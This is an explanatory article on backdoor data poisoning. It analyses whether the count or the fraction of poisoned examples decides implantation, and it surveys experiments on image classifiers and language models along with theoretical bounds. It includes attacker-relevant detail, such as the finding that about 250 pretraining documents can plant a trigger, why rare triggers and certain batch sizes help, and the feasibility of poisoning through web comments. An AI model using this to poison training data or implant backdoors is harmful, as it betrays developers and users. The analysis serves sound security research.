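# How the ratio of benign to poisoned training data affects whether a backdoor can be implanted

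## Backdoors, poison counts and poison fractions

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a sticker in a photograph, an odd phrase in a prompt or, for models that work on graphs, a small attached cluster of nodes. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means getting tampered examples into the training data. Each of these poisoned examples ties the trigger to the behaviour the attacker wants. The rest of the training data is called benign or clean.

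Experiments on language models in 2025 cast serious doubt on dilution, the weakening of a backdoor when benign data is added and the number of poisoned examples stays the same. Dilution had long been the default expectation because training sets are large and an attacker can usually reach only a small part of them. That expectation lasted partly because most earlier work measured poison as a fraction of the training set, which could not have revealed the problem.

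### An image backdoor and a text backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a detector of American traffic signs on photographs that included some doctored stop signs, each with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note and the label "speed limit". The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without poison. They then put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed the sign, which the detector classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

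In the cruder text example, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor during pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of general text, before the shorter fine-tuning on selected examples. A few hundred of the pretraining documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The resulting models continued ordinary prompts sensibly but produced gibberish when a prompt ended with the trigger phrase.

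Two numbers describe how well such an attack has worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour, which was 90.3% for the yellow square. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves correctly. An attacker wants both to be high, since nobody will deploy a model that fails on ordinary inputs. For classifiers, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) note in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* that the test images for ASR should come from every class except the attacker's target class. A speed-limit sign with a yellow square on it would be labelled "speed limit" even without a backdoor, which would inflate the ASR.

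For text, papers measure attack success differently, so their ASR figures are not always on the same scale. Souly and colleagues use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a passage is, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and count a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) counts a response as gibberish once its perplexity passes 100, and the share of such responses serves as an ASR. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to software. It gives the agent 32 tries at each prompt and scores the attack as successful if any one of them goes wrong, which is far more generous than allowing a single try.

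Clean accuracy can also miss misbehavior. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack in which an agent issues a malicious command alongside the correct one. The agent can score as accurate on a trigger-free request even if it also issues the malicious command, so the paper reports the rate of these misfires separately.

### Counting the poison

Write P for the poison count, the absolute number of poisoned examples, and N for the number of benign ones. The benign-to-poisoned ratio is R = N/P. The poison fraction is the poisoned share of the whole:

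ρ = P/(N + P) = 1/(1 + R), and so R = 1/ρ − 1.

If a dataset has 100 poisoned examples and 9,900 benign ones, the ratio of benign to poisoned examples, R, is 99, and the poisoned fraction, ρ, is 1%. When poison is rare, R is close to 1/ρ. For example, a ρ of 0.1% means there are 999 benign examples for every poisoned one.

Most papers use "poisoning ratio" or "poisoning rate" to mean the fraction ρ, as Guo and colleagues do. But in their experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues added tampered copies of a share p of the training images and kept the originals, so p equals P/N. A p of 10% is then a ρ of 9.1%, and a p of 100% is a ρ of only 50%. The difference is negligible at the tiny fractions typical of language models.

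For classifiers, it is also useful to know the class poison fraction, the share of one class's examples that are poisoned, because poison often sits in a single class. If an attacker alters 500 images in one class of a dataset of 50,000 images split equally into ten classes, ρ is 1% but the class poison fraction is 10%. With a hundred equal classes, those 500 images would be the entire class. The class poison fraction matters most for clean-label attacks, in which the altered images keep labels that look correct, because the attacker has to use images that already belong to the target class. Adding 10,000 benign images to the other classes raises R but does not change the class poison fraction.

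### Three ways to raise the ratio

To study the effect of a higher R, an experimenter can raise it in three ways. Suppose the dataset starts with 100,000 examples, 1,000 of which are poisoned.

| Change | P | N | R | ρ | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 99,000 | 99 | 1% | original |
| Replace poisoned examples with benign ones | 100 | 99,900 | 999 | 0.1% | original |
| Add benign data | 1,000 | 999,000 | 999 | 0.1% | original |
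| Enlarge data and model together | 1,000 | 999,000 | 999 | 0.1% | larger |

All three changes end at the same ratio, and a paper that reports only "0.1% poison" could have made any of them.

The most common experimental design lowers the amount of poison while keeping the dataset size fixed. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens and lowered the poison from 0.1% to 0.0001% in tenfold steps. Their gibberish backdoor still worked at 0.001%, even after the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. But because the total size T never changes, the fraction ρ = P/T is proportional to the count P, and plotting ASR against either gives the same curve. At 0.001%, the attacker had supplied a million tokens. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, a million should still be enough if the count is what matters, but the attacker would need a hundred million if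 it is the fraction. The results fit both possibilities equally well, and more precise measurements at the same dataset size would not distinguish them.

Adding benign data to a fixed set of poisoned examples separates the poison count P from the poison fraction ρ, since ρ falls while P stays the same. Souly and colleagues did this in fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. However, more data usually means more training steps, so a change in ASR might come from longer training. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, checked for this by training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as their largest mixture took.

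Clarke and colleagues also ran the first two designs side by side, on a backdoor that makes a model answer in German when a certain name appears in the prompt, and got curves with different shapes. When they added clean data to 5,000 poisoned examples, the rate of German answers climbed. When they held the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share, the rate peaked at 30% poison and was zero at both ends of the range. Viewed separately, the two graphs suggest rather different effects of clean data. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples independently over 161 training runs, so the same runs can be sorted by count or by fraction to see which explains more of the results.

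Enlarging the data and the model together is closest to what developers do. Souly and colleagues did this for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), following a common rule of thumb, the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount, of about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. But this changes two things at once. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could hide a real effect of diluting the poison. To help separate the two effects, they also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, keeping model size fixed.

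### Why most papers report percentages

Much of the literature uses the fixed-size design, which is a bit surprising given how little it can settle. This is partly for convenience, since image researchers mostly use standard benchmarks that never change size. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for instance, covers MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) at poison fractions that include 5% and 20%, and reports ASRs between 96.67% and 100%. Researchers who use a fixed benchmark don't have to ask whether 5% works because of the fraction or because 5% of the dataset is a lot of images.

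The use of percentages also reflects a convention about attackers. Gu and colleagues noted in 2017 that research on poisoned training sets typically assumed an attacker who could influence a fixed proportion of the data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that studies keep to fractions of 5% or lower because an outsider controls little of the data and has to avoid alerting the model's builder. Using a percentage to express how weak the attacker is makes sense, but it carries an assumption about scale that few papers tested. Souly and colleagues found that earlier work on poisoning after pretraining often reported the ratio but not the number of examples, and that none of it examined how success changes with the mixture.

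### From percentages to documents

The poisoned documents in the experiments of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, and their largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. An attacker with 0.1% of that corpus, the budget that Zhang and colleagues mostly assume, would be supplying 260 million tokens:

0.001 × 260,000,000,000 / 1,680 ≈ 155,000 documents.

The 250 poisoned documents contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the corpus, which leaves about 620,000 benign tokens for each poisoned one. This fraction and the previous one could both be called "tiny", but they differ by a factor of about 620.

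Converting a percentage of tokens into a number of documents requires knowing how long the documents are. The lowest rate that Hu and colleagues tried was 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or 500,000 tokens, which they spread over 2,500 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. The 420,000-token attack above used a similar amount of text but only 250 documents. It is not obvious in advance whether a model responds to the percentage of tokens or the number of documents.

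The gap between 250 and 155,000 poisoned documents is large enough to change how serious the threat is. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text posted in public web comments would end up in a training corpus. The estimate, about 0.13%, is the product of three probabilities: that a page has a comment section (3.4%), that the comment survives text extraction (71.9%), and that the page then passes the quality filters (5.5%). At that rate, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider within reach of automated commenting. Getting 155,000 in would take about 120 million pages.

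Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers worked on the 2025 experiments, calls writing 250 documents "trivial compared to creating millions", but it also argues that this matters less than it might seem, because attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get anything into a particular training set. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could always make the page longer. This seems right for an attacker with a guaranteed way in. It applies less well to the route that Graf and colleagues studied, where each attempt succeeds only by chance and the effort required depends entirely on the number of attempts.

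How much a filter must catch also depends on whether a backdoor requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed fraction of the corpus. A filter that catches 99% of 155,000 poisoned documents still lets 1,550 through, which is far too few if the attack requires a fixed fraction but more than enough if it requires only 250 documents.

A percentage suits an attacker who can poison more documents as the corpus grows, but such attackers may be rarer than they seem. Zhang and colleagues defended their 0.1% budget using Wikipedia as an example. They estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3% of the pretraining data for the open model OLMo, so the attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that data. But Wikipedia does not grow as fast as web crawls. Graf and colleagues found that it made up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a more recent corpus. The two Wikipedia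 figures are not strictly comparable, because 4.3% is a share of data volume and 0.067% is a share of documents. Still, an attacker confined to one source will generally control a smaller share of the corpus as it grows.

This is also why people trusted large datasets to protect against backdoors. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is about 7,100 documents of the length above. The same percentage is 155,000 documents for the 13-billion-parameter model and some six million for a corpus of ten trillion tokens. If a backdoor requires a fixed fraction, the attack gets harder with each new generation of models, even if no one adds any defences. If it requires a fixed count, the attack gets easier, because a bigger crawl offers more places to leave the same few documents. Souly and colleagues had reason to suspect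 a fixed count before they ran any experiments, because larger models can learn from fewer examples. It is hard to say whether the extra benign data or the faster learning should have the larger effect without looking at what each kind of example does to a model during training.

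## How benign and poisoned examples compete during training

A neural network learns in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from those in the examples. It then computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Poisoned examples go through the same procedure as benign ones. Benign examples interfere with learning the backdoor only if fitting them makes the poisoned examples harder to fit, which is often not the case.

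### The split loss

Training minimises the average loss over all N + P examples. A share ρ of them is poisoned, so the average splits into two parts:

L(θ) = (1 − ρ) L_clean(θ) + ρ L_backdoor(θ).

Here θ is the model's parameters, L_clean is the average loss on the benign examples and L_backdoor is the average loss on the poisoned ones. At a ρ of 0.1%, the clean part has 999 times the weight of the backdoor part, but this affects the outcome only if the two parts conflict. A stop sign with a yellow square and one without it are different inputs, and a large enough network can label them differently. If some θ brings both losses to zero, it minimises the total for any ρ above zero. The poisoned fraction then affects only the speed of learning, because the poisoned examples' share of the average gradient is proportional to ρ.

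A model with limited capacity may have no such setting. In an extreme case, a linear classifier cannot tie one trigger pattern to two different target classes, so Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) had to give each class its own trigger in *Backdoor Learning Curves*.

Regularisation, which usually means a penalty on large parameters, creates a milder conflict, because learning the backdoor now has a cost. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, add such a penalty to the split loss and solve the problem exactly for linear models trained with squared error. With the ordinary classification signal left out, plenty of data and a trigger of unit strength, their solution reduces to

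backdoor strength = ρ / (ρ + v + k).

A strength of 1 means that the model responds fully to the trigger. Here k is the weight of the penalty, and v is the variance of the data along the trigger, or how much inputs already vary in the direction the trigger shifts them. If v and k are both zero, the strength is 1 at any ρ, as in the argument above. If v + k = 0.01, the strength is 0.91 at a ρ of 10%, 0.5 at 1% and 0.09 at 0.1%.

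The number of poisoned examples can still matter here, depending on how the penalty is weighed. Flynn and colleagues weigh it against the average loss. If a training method instead weighs a fixed penalty K against the sum of the losses, k is K/(N + P), which shrinks as the dataset grows. With v at zero, the strength is then P/(P + K), which doesn't depend on N. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) use a summed loss of this kind for linear classifiers and prove that a single poisoned example can suffice if it is extreme enough.

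### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà and colleagues measured how strongly regularisation slows the learning of a backdoor. They multiplied the loss on the poisoned examples by a weight β, raised β from 0 to 1, and plotted the loss on triggered test images against β. A steep drop near β = 0 means that the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned examples have little weight.

Most of the classifiers in the study were simple, trained on 1,500 examples to distinguish two kinds of image, with poisoning rates of 1%, 10% or 20%. The flexible classifiers learned the backdoor quickly even at a low poisoning rate. The strongly regularised ones learned it slowly, and some settings gave high accuracy on clean data while the backdoor mostly failed. With a larger or more visible trigger, fewer settings had this result. The study's explanation is that learning the backdoor on top of the original task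 requires a more complicated decision rule, which strong regularisation prevents. The weights of the linear classifiers grew as they learned the backdoor, which is consistent with this explanation.

They also fine-tuned two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on ten classes of photographs. Clean accuracy was between 95.7% and 98.9% in every run.

| Network | Epochs (passes over the data) | ASR at 5% poison | ASR at 15% poison |
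|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 41.6% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 52.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72.0% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 80.7% | 95.1% |

The larger network gained about 30 points over the smaller one at 5% poison but only about six at 15%, so extra capacity seems to matter most when poison is scarce. The effect of longer training is harder to interpret. Cinà and colleagues treat extra epochs as extra complexity, but a model trained for 50 epochs also trains on each poisoned image five times as often, which could explain the gain without any change in complexity. The dataset stayed the same size, so tripling the poisoned fraction also tripled the number of poisoned images.

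Their advice is to regularise as much as accuracy allows. This seems sensible for a small classifier with a narrow job, but it is less useful for large language models, whose developers want as much capacity as they can afford.

### Pushes that add up

For a model with capacity to spare, ρ controls the speed of learning, and a slow process can still finish if it runs for long enough. Suppose each batch has B examples, and each step moves the parameters by the learning rate η times the batch's average gradient. A batch contains ρB poisoned examples on average, and one pass over the data takes (N + P)/B steps. Multiplying the two gives

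ρB × (N + P)/B = P.

Over one pass, the total push from the poisoned examples is therefore η/B times the sum of their P gradients, regardless of N. If an attacker has 250 poisoned examples and the benign data grows from a million examples to a billion, the average push from the poisoned examples per step falls to about a thousandth of what it was, but the pass takes about a thousand times as many steps.

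The claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their fraction of the data depends on the developer training for a fixed number of passes. If the developer fixes the number of steps instead, adding benign data reduces how many poisoned examples the model sees before training stops, so the fraction determines whether the backdoor is implanted. Language-model pretraining is usually close to a single pass over the data, which makes the number the more relevant measure.

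Souly and colleagues tested this by resuming the pretraining of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data poisoned to implant a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. After the same number of poisoned examples, the runs had similar attack success rates, even though those with lower poison rates had included much more benign text.

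However, the effects of poisoned examples did not simply add up. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each poisoned batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They hypothesize that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, so fifty examples in one batch would have less effect than fifty spread over many. This is plausible because the program computes all the gradients in a batch from the same parameters, so one example's gradient cannot reflect what the model learns from the others.

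A backdoor can also fail to form when the poisoned examples are spread too thinly. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 poisoned and 100,000 benign examples, and the backdoor never appeared with batches of 16, 32 or 64. It appeared in some runs with batches of 128 and 256, which hold about one poisoned example on average. At a batch size of 128, adding benign data weakened the backdoor even though the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. Its rate peaked at 10% and 24% in the two runs with 25,000 benign examples, and at 0% and 2% in the two with 200,000. But with 1,500 poisoned examples, the peak rate stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of benign data they tried, up to 400,000 examples.

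The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, may be part of the reason. The sum above assumes the simplest rule, but in one set of runs Clarke and colleagues found that models trained with that rule never learned the backdoor, while models trained with AdamW, a common adaptive optimiser, did. Adaptive optimisers rescale each step according to the size of recent gradients, so how much a poisoned example changes the model depends partly on the examples around it. The number of poisoned examples is therefore a good but inexact guide to whether the backdoor will be implanted.

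### A toy model of forgetting

The sum also ignores anything that benign steps do to the backdoor. A toy model with assumed numbers shows how much this could matter. Let each poisoned example add an amount a to the backdoor's strength, and let each benign example multiply the strength by 1 − λ, where λ is tiny. If the poisoned examples are evenly spaced, the strength at the end of training is approximately

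aP × (1 − e^(−λN)) / (λN).

With P = 250 and λ = 10⁻⁸, so that each benign example removes a hundred-millionth of the backdoor, the results are as follows.

| Benign examples (N) | λN | Final strength |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.01 | about 249a |
| 10⁸ | 1 | about 158a |
| 10¹⁰ | 100 | about 3a |

When N is far below 1/λ, which is 100 million here, the strength is close to aP. It depends on the number of poisoned examples, and going from a thousand benign examples to a million barely reduces it. When N is far above 1/λ, the strength is roughly a/(λR), so it depends on the ratio. By then, only poisoned examples from about the last 100 million examples still have much effect. At an N of 10¹⁰, there are two or three of these, so the strength varies between about 3a just after a poisoned example and 2a just before the next.

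Suppose the backdoor becomes visible at a strength of 150a. The attacker then needs about 151 poisoned examples for a million benign ones, 237 for a hundred million, and 15,000 for ten billion. Someone who ran experiments only up to a hundred million benign examples would see a nearly constant requirement and might reasonably expect it to stay that way.

Models that learn faster, such as larger ones, have a higher a, which offsets some of the forgetting. Timing also matters, since 250 poisoned examples at the very end of training would leave a strength of 250a regardless of N. The real λ is unlikely to be exactly zero, because Souly and colleagues saw the ASR fall slowly when they continued pretraining on clean text. It may not be constant, and it probably differs between triggers.

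### How far the gradients interfere

Gradients offer a way to estimate what a benign step does to a backdoor. To a first approximation, a small step on benign examples changes the backdoor loss by

−η × |g_clean| × |g_backdoor| × cos φ,

where g_clean and g_backdoor are the two gradients and φ is the angle between them. At 90° the gradients are orthogonal and the change is zero, so benign training leaves the backdoor alone. Above 90° a benign step raises the backdoor loss and undoes some of the learning. Below 90° it lowers the backdoor loss.

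In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured this angle for more than a dozen attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, averaging the gradients over batches of 1,024 benign and triggered images. By the end of training, the angle was 79° for a simple patch like the one on Gu and colleagues' stop signs, and between 61° and 75° for nearly all the other attacks. The exception, at 43°, was an attack whose trigger combines ordinary image features.

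Zhang, Cheng and colleagues count about 70° as orthogonal for deep networks, which is generous. The cosine of 70° is 0.34, whereas two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions would be almost exactly 90° apart. But every angle they report is below 90°, and by the formula above, a benign step at such an angle slightly helps the backdoor. Their measurements therefore show no sign that benign images weaken the backdoor, at least on average over the whole network. They interpret a small angle as a sign that the backdoor and the ordinary task share parts of the network, which makes the backdoor harder to remove without harming the task.

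The angle also hardly changed as the share of poison rose from 1% to 50%, which lowers R from 99 to 1. For the patch, it was 78° at 1% poison, 79° at 10% and 80° at 50%. For a trigger that subtly warps the image, it was 61°, 60° and 64° at the same rates. How much the two tasks interfere seems to depend on the trigger and very little on the mixture.

The models also learned the backdoors faster than the clean task. After 10 of the 100 epochs, the ASR was at least 93% for every attack, while clean accuracy was still between 68% and 82%. A trigger is probably easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog, since it looks much the same in every poisoned image and its gradients point in similar directions. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues prove that, under an idealised form of orthogonality, the model's outputs on triggered inputs stay fixed while it learns the clean task. This agrees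 with one of their experiments, in which the ASR was still 100% after 100 further epochs on benign images alone. For these attacks at least, λ looks very small, though small image classifiers may be a poor guide to language models.

### Triggers that occur in benign data

The benign examples so far have not contained the trigger. If the trigger is an ordinary phrase, some of them will, followed by perfectly normal text, and these examples contradict the poison directly. Let q be the rate at which benign examples contain the trigger. There are then about qN contradicting examples, and the poisoned share of all the trigger's occurrences is

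P / (P + qN) = 1 / (1 + qR).

The right-hand side depends on P and N only through their ratio. This is a second way the ratio can determine the outcome, and it doesn't require forgetting. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned examples whose trigger is a phrase found in one benign example in a million, then with a million benign examples the phrase occurs naturally about once, and 99.6% of its occurrences are poisoned. With a billion benign examples, it occurs naturally about 1,000 times, and the poisoned share is 20%. The attacker would need 250,000 poisoned examples to get back to 99.6%. If the trigger never occurs naturally, q is zero and the share is 100% regardless of the dataset's size.

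If a trigger appears in both benign and poisoned examples and nothing else in the input distinguishes them, a language model that fits its training data well will show the backdoor behaviour with a probability close to the poisoned share of those examples. At a share of 20%, the attack success rate (ASR) would be about 20% if outputs are sampled according to the model's probabilities, and close to zero if the model always gives its most probable output.

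A direct test would hold P fixed and increase N for triggers of different natural frequencies. Such tests seem to be scarce. The closest evidence comes from Flynn and colleagues, because the variance v in their formula has nearly the same role as q. If a trigger appears in only a small share q of the benign data, its variance there is about q, and without a penalty the formula gives almost exactly P/(P + qN). Flynn and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images at 5% poison, with triggers along directions in which the images vary either a lot or very little. The attack worked best along the directions of least variation, which they attribute to the classifier having little signal there to counteract the shift. This supports the argument about rare triggers, though a direction in pixel space is quite different from a phrase in a document.

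The formula may also overstate the protection, because models can use context. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained some classifiers to respond to the trigger only on images of one chosen class and to label images of other classes correctly even when the trigger was present. The ASR was between 89% and 96% on the chosen class and below 4% elsewhere. The models still learned a backdoor despite many examples that contradicted it, but it was limited to the chosen class. Natural occurrences of a trigger phrase could likewise narrow a backdoor without preventing it if the poisoned documents differ from ordinary ones in some other way that the model can detect.

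### When benign data supplies a contrast

Benign examples that lack the trigger can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues tried to implant a backdoor that makes a model answer in German when a prompt contains a particular name. Their poisoned examples contain no German, only lists of numbers that a copy of the model, instructed to speak only German, wrote in reply to prompts containing the name. Adding 100,000 benign lists to 5,000 poisoned ones raised the rate of German answers from zero to 72%.

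Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always occur together, so the data cannot determine which of them goes with German. Regularisation favours the task, because it is the stronger feature and explaining the data with it takes a smaller change to the model. Benign lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that the model ties to the trigger is

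1 / (1 + c/P + c/(b + sN)).

The constants b and c describe how strongly the penalty holds back the task and the trigger, and s runs from 0 for unrelated benign data to 1 for benign data that matches the poison exactly. With the illustrative values b = 50 and c = 1,500, the share for 5,000 poisoned examples is 3% without benign data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched benign examples. Adding unrelated data leaves the share at 3%. The share cannot exceed P/(P + c), however much benign data there is. This ceiling is 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples and 25% for 500. It has the same form as P/(P + K) above because both weigh a fixed penalty against a sum over examples.

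Measurements inside the network fit this account. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training shifted a late layer's activity in the direction corresponding to speaking German. In a model trained only on 100,000 poisoned examples, the shift was 100 units for prompts with the trigger name and 51 for prompts with other names or none. In a model trained on 5,000 of those examples plus 100,000 benign ones, the shift was 600 units for prompts with the trigger name, while the shift for other prompts was nearly at right angles to the German direction.

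The regression model implies that no number of poisoned examples should work alone, but 50,000 were enough to teach the backdoor to Gemma, a small open model from Google. The regression model also has no batches, so it cannot reproduce the decline that Clarke and colleagues found when they spread 500 poisoned examples too thinly. The contrast effect does not extend to benign data in general, since the German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced all the benign number lists with ordinary instructions and answers.

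## Mathematical results on how much poison is needed

Several theorems show how much poison is enough to implant a backdoor. Some give a number of poisoned examples that does not depend on the benign data, while others give a fraction of the dataset or a number that grows with the dataset. The results differ mostly because they assume different learners and different amounts of overlap between the trigger and the benign inputs.

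### Dividing the risk by the poison fraction

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study a classifier with two labels. The attacker picks each training example with probability ρ, adds a fixed trigger to it and changes its label to the target. The learner estimates the probability of each label, and its risk is the average error of those estimates. For absolute or squared error, their main bound has the form

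backdoor risk ≤ overall risk / ρ + constant × overlap / ρ.

The overall risk is the risk on the same mixture of clean and triggered inputs that the model trained on. The overlap is the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average in the direction of the trigger.

The bound divides by ρ because, in the worst case, all of the model's errors fall on triggered inputs, which make up only a share ρ of the mixture. If the overall risk is 0.1% and ρ is 1%, the backdoor risk could be as high as 10%. If ρ is also 0.1%, the backdoor risk could be 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

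This looks like an argument for dilution, since 1/ρ is roughly the benign-to-poisoned ratio. But more benign data also lowers the overall risk. Suppose there is no overlap and the overall risk falls as a/n^γ, where n = N + P is the size of the dataset. Since ρ = P/n,

backdoor risk ≤ (a/n^γ) × (n/P) = a × n^(1−γ) / P.

If the risk falls as 1/n, then γ is 1, n cancels, and the bound depends only on the poison count P. If the risk falls as 1/√n, the bound is a√n/P, so P must grow as √n to hold the bound constant. For methods that assume little about the data, such as nearest neighbours, Wang and colleagues give a typical rate of n^(−2/(p+2)), where p is the number of input features. The last row of the table uses p = 10.

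| Overall risk falls as | P needed for the same bound | Increase in P if n grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | constant | none |
| 1/√n | proportional to √n | 10 times |
| 1/n^(1/6) | proportional to n^(5/6) | 46 times |

The required fraction falls in every row, even when the required count rises. The √n row can overstate the required count. A model with a fixed number of parameters typically has a squared error that falls as 1/n and an absolute error that falls as 1/√n. The bound for squared error then depends only on P, and a small squared error on triggered inputs implies a small absolute error too. In that case the √n appears only because the bound is loose, and an attacker would not need more poison as n grows.

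Wang and colleagues derive rates for a fixed ρ, but the table goes beyond their theorem by assuming that the same rates hold as ρ shrinks. They leave open when a backdoor can still work as ρ approaches zero, and conjecture that the answer depends on the data and the learning algorithm. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a vote among the k most similar training examples. If triggered inputs resemble only each other, slightly more than k/2 poisoned examples should win the vote regardless of N. But people usually increase k as the dataset grows, so the attacker needs more poisoned examples.

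The overlap term, by contrast, does not shrink with more data. It is close to qR, the trigger's natural frequency times the ratio, a product that also determined the outcome for triggers that occur in benign text. Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the backdoor risk that depends on how many clean inputs lie near the triggered ones, so overlap must do some damage to the attack. If clean inputs do not vary in the trigger's direction, the overlap is zero, and Wang and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily weak trigger then succeeds at any fixed ρ given enough data.

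### A count that leaves out the benign data

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, derive a sufficient poison count that does not involve N. Their learner chooses from a fixed class of classifiers and always picks one that makes no errors on the training set, including the poisoned examples. To get an ASR of at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the attacker needs a count of the order of

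P ≈ (V + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of points to which the classifiers can assign every possible combination of labels.

The proof is essentially that the same expression gives the number of examples needed to learn an ordinary task. Giving the target label to triggered inputs is a second task with its own P training examples, and a learner that gets all of them right will, with high probability, get most new triggered inputs right too. Benign examples can rule out some classifiers, but this learner will still choose only a classifier that gets every poisoned example right. Manoj and Blum point out that the poisoned fraction can therefore be vanishingly small as long as the number of poisoned examples is large enough. The result agrees with the first row of the table above, because the error of a learner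 that fits all its training data falls roughly as V/n, and dividing by ρ gives V/P.

The theorem requires spare capacity, which Manoj and Blum measure as memorization capacity, the number of sets of unusual inputs that the class can label in any way while staying correct on normal data. The attack above works if this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker, but no amount of poison works if it is zero. A linear classifier on d-dimensional inputs has a capacity of at least d − s when real data vary in only s dimensions, because it can put any weight on the unused directions without changing its predictions on real data. If the data instead fill a solid region in every direction, a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin has zero capacity, since any change to the boundary misclassifies some real inputs.

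The counts in the theorem are much larger than those in experiments. A linear classifier for images of 784 pixels has a V of 785, so an ASR of 90% with 99% confidence requires about 7,900 poisoned images, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. A neural network's V is usually at least on the order of its number of parameters, so the theorem would require billions of poisoned examples for the models that Souly and colleagues backdoored with 250 documents, and more for larger models. The theorem therefore suggests why the amount of benign data might not matter, but it doesn't explain why so few poisoned examples are enough.

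It does fit the existence of a threshold. Clarke and colleagues found that a backdoor on handwritten digits needed a minimum number of poisoned digits, no matter how many clean ones they added. In the runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, whether the backdoor formed depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data.

The proof depends mainly on the assumption that the learner makes no training errors. Ignoring the poison entirely raises a learner's training error by only ρ. The fraction therefore matters again for a learner that is allowed an error of 0.1%, because it can ignore 250 poisoned examples in a million (0.025% of the data) but not 250 in 10,000 (2.5%).

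Manoj and Blum give an example of a stricter learner, which considers only linear classifiers that separate the classes by as wide a margin as the clean data allow. If the trigger is smaller than that margin and there is enough clean and poisoned data, no such classifier fits all of it, which is a sign that something is wrong with the dataset. A learner designed to resist poison might do better. Under the lethal dose conjecture, the best such learners can tolerate a number of poisoned examples that grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

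### One extreme example

The theorem of Peinemann and colleagues replaces a large number of poisoned examples with a single very large one. They consider a linear classifier with weights f that minimises

½‖f‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x),

where the sum runs over the training examples, y is the label (1 or −1) and C sets how much the examples count against the penalty on large weights. An example stops contributing once the classifier gets it right with a score of at least 1.

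The attacker adds one example of length r in a random direction. Let M be the length of the longest clean input, and let τ be an upper limit on the cosine between the poisoned example and any clean one, so that τ = 0 means they are all at right angles. With high probability, one poisoned example is enough if

r > ½ (NτM + √(N²τ²M² + 4/C)).

The formula can be proved by contradiction. At the minimum, f equals C times the sum of yx over all examples that still contribute. Suppose the poisoned example is one of them. It adds Cr² to its own score, while each of the N clean examples can subtract at most CτMr. If Cr² − CNτMr is at least 1, the poisoned example's score is also at least 1, which contradicts the assumption. Solving for r gives the formula.

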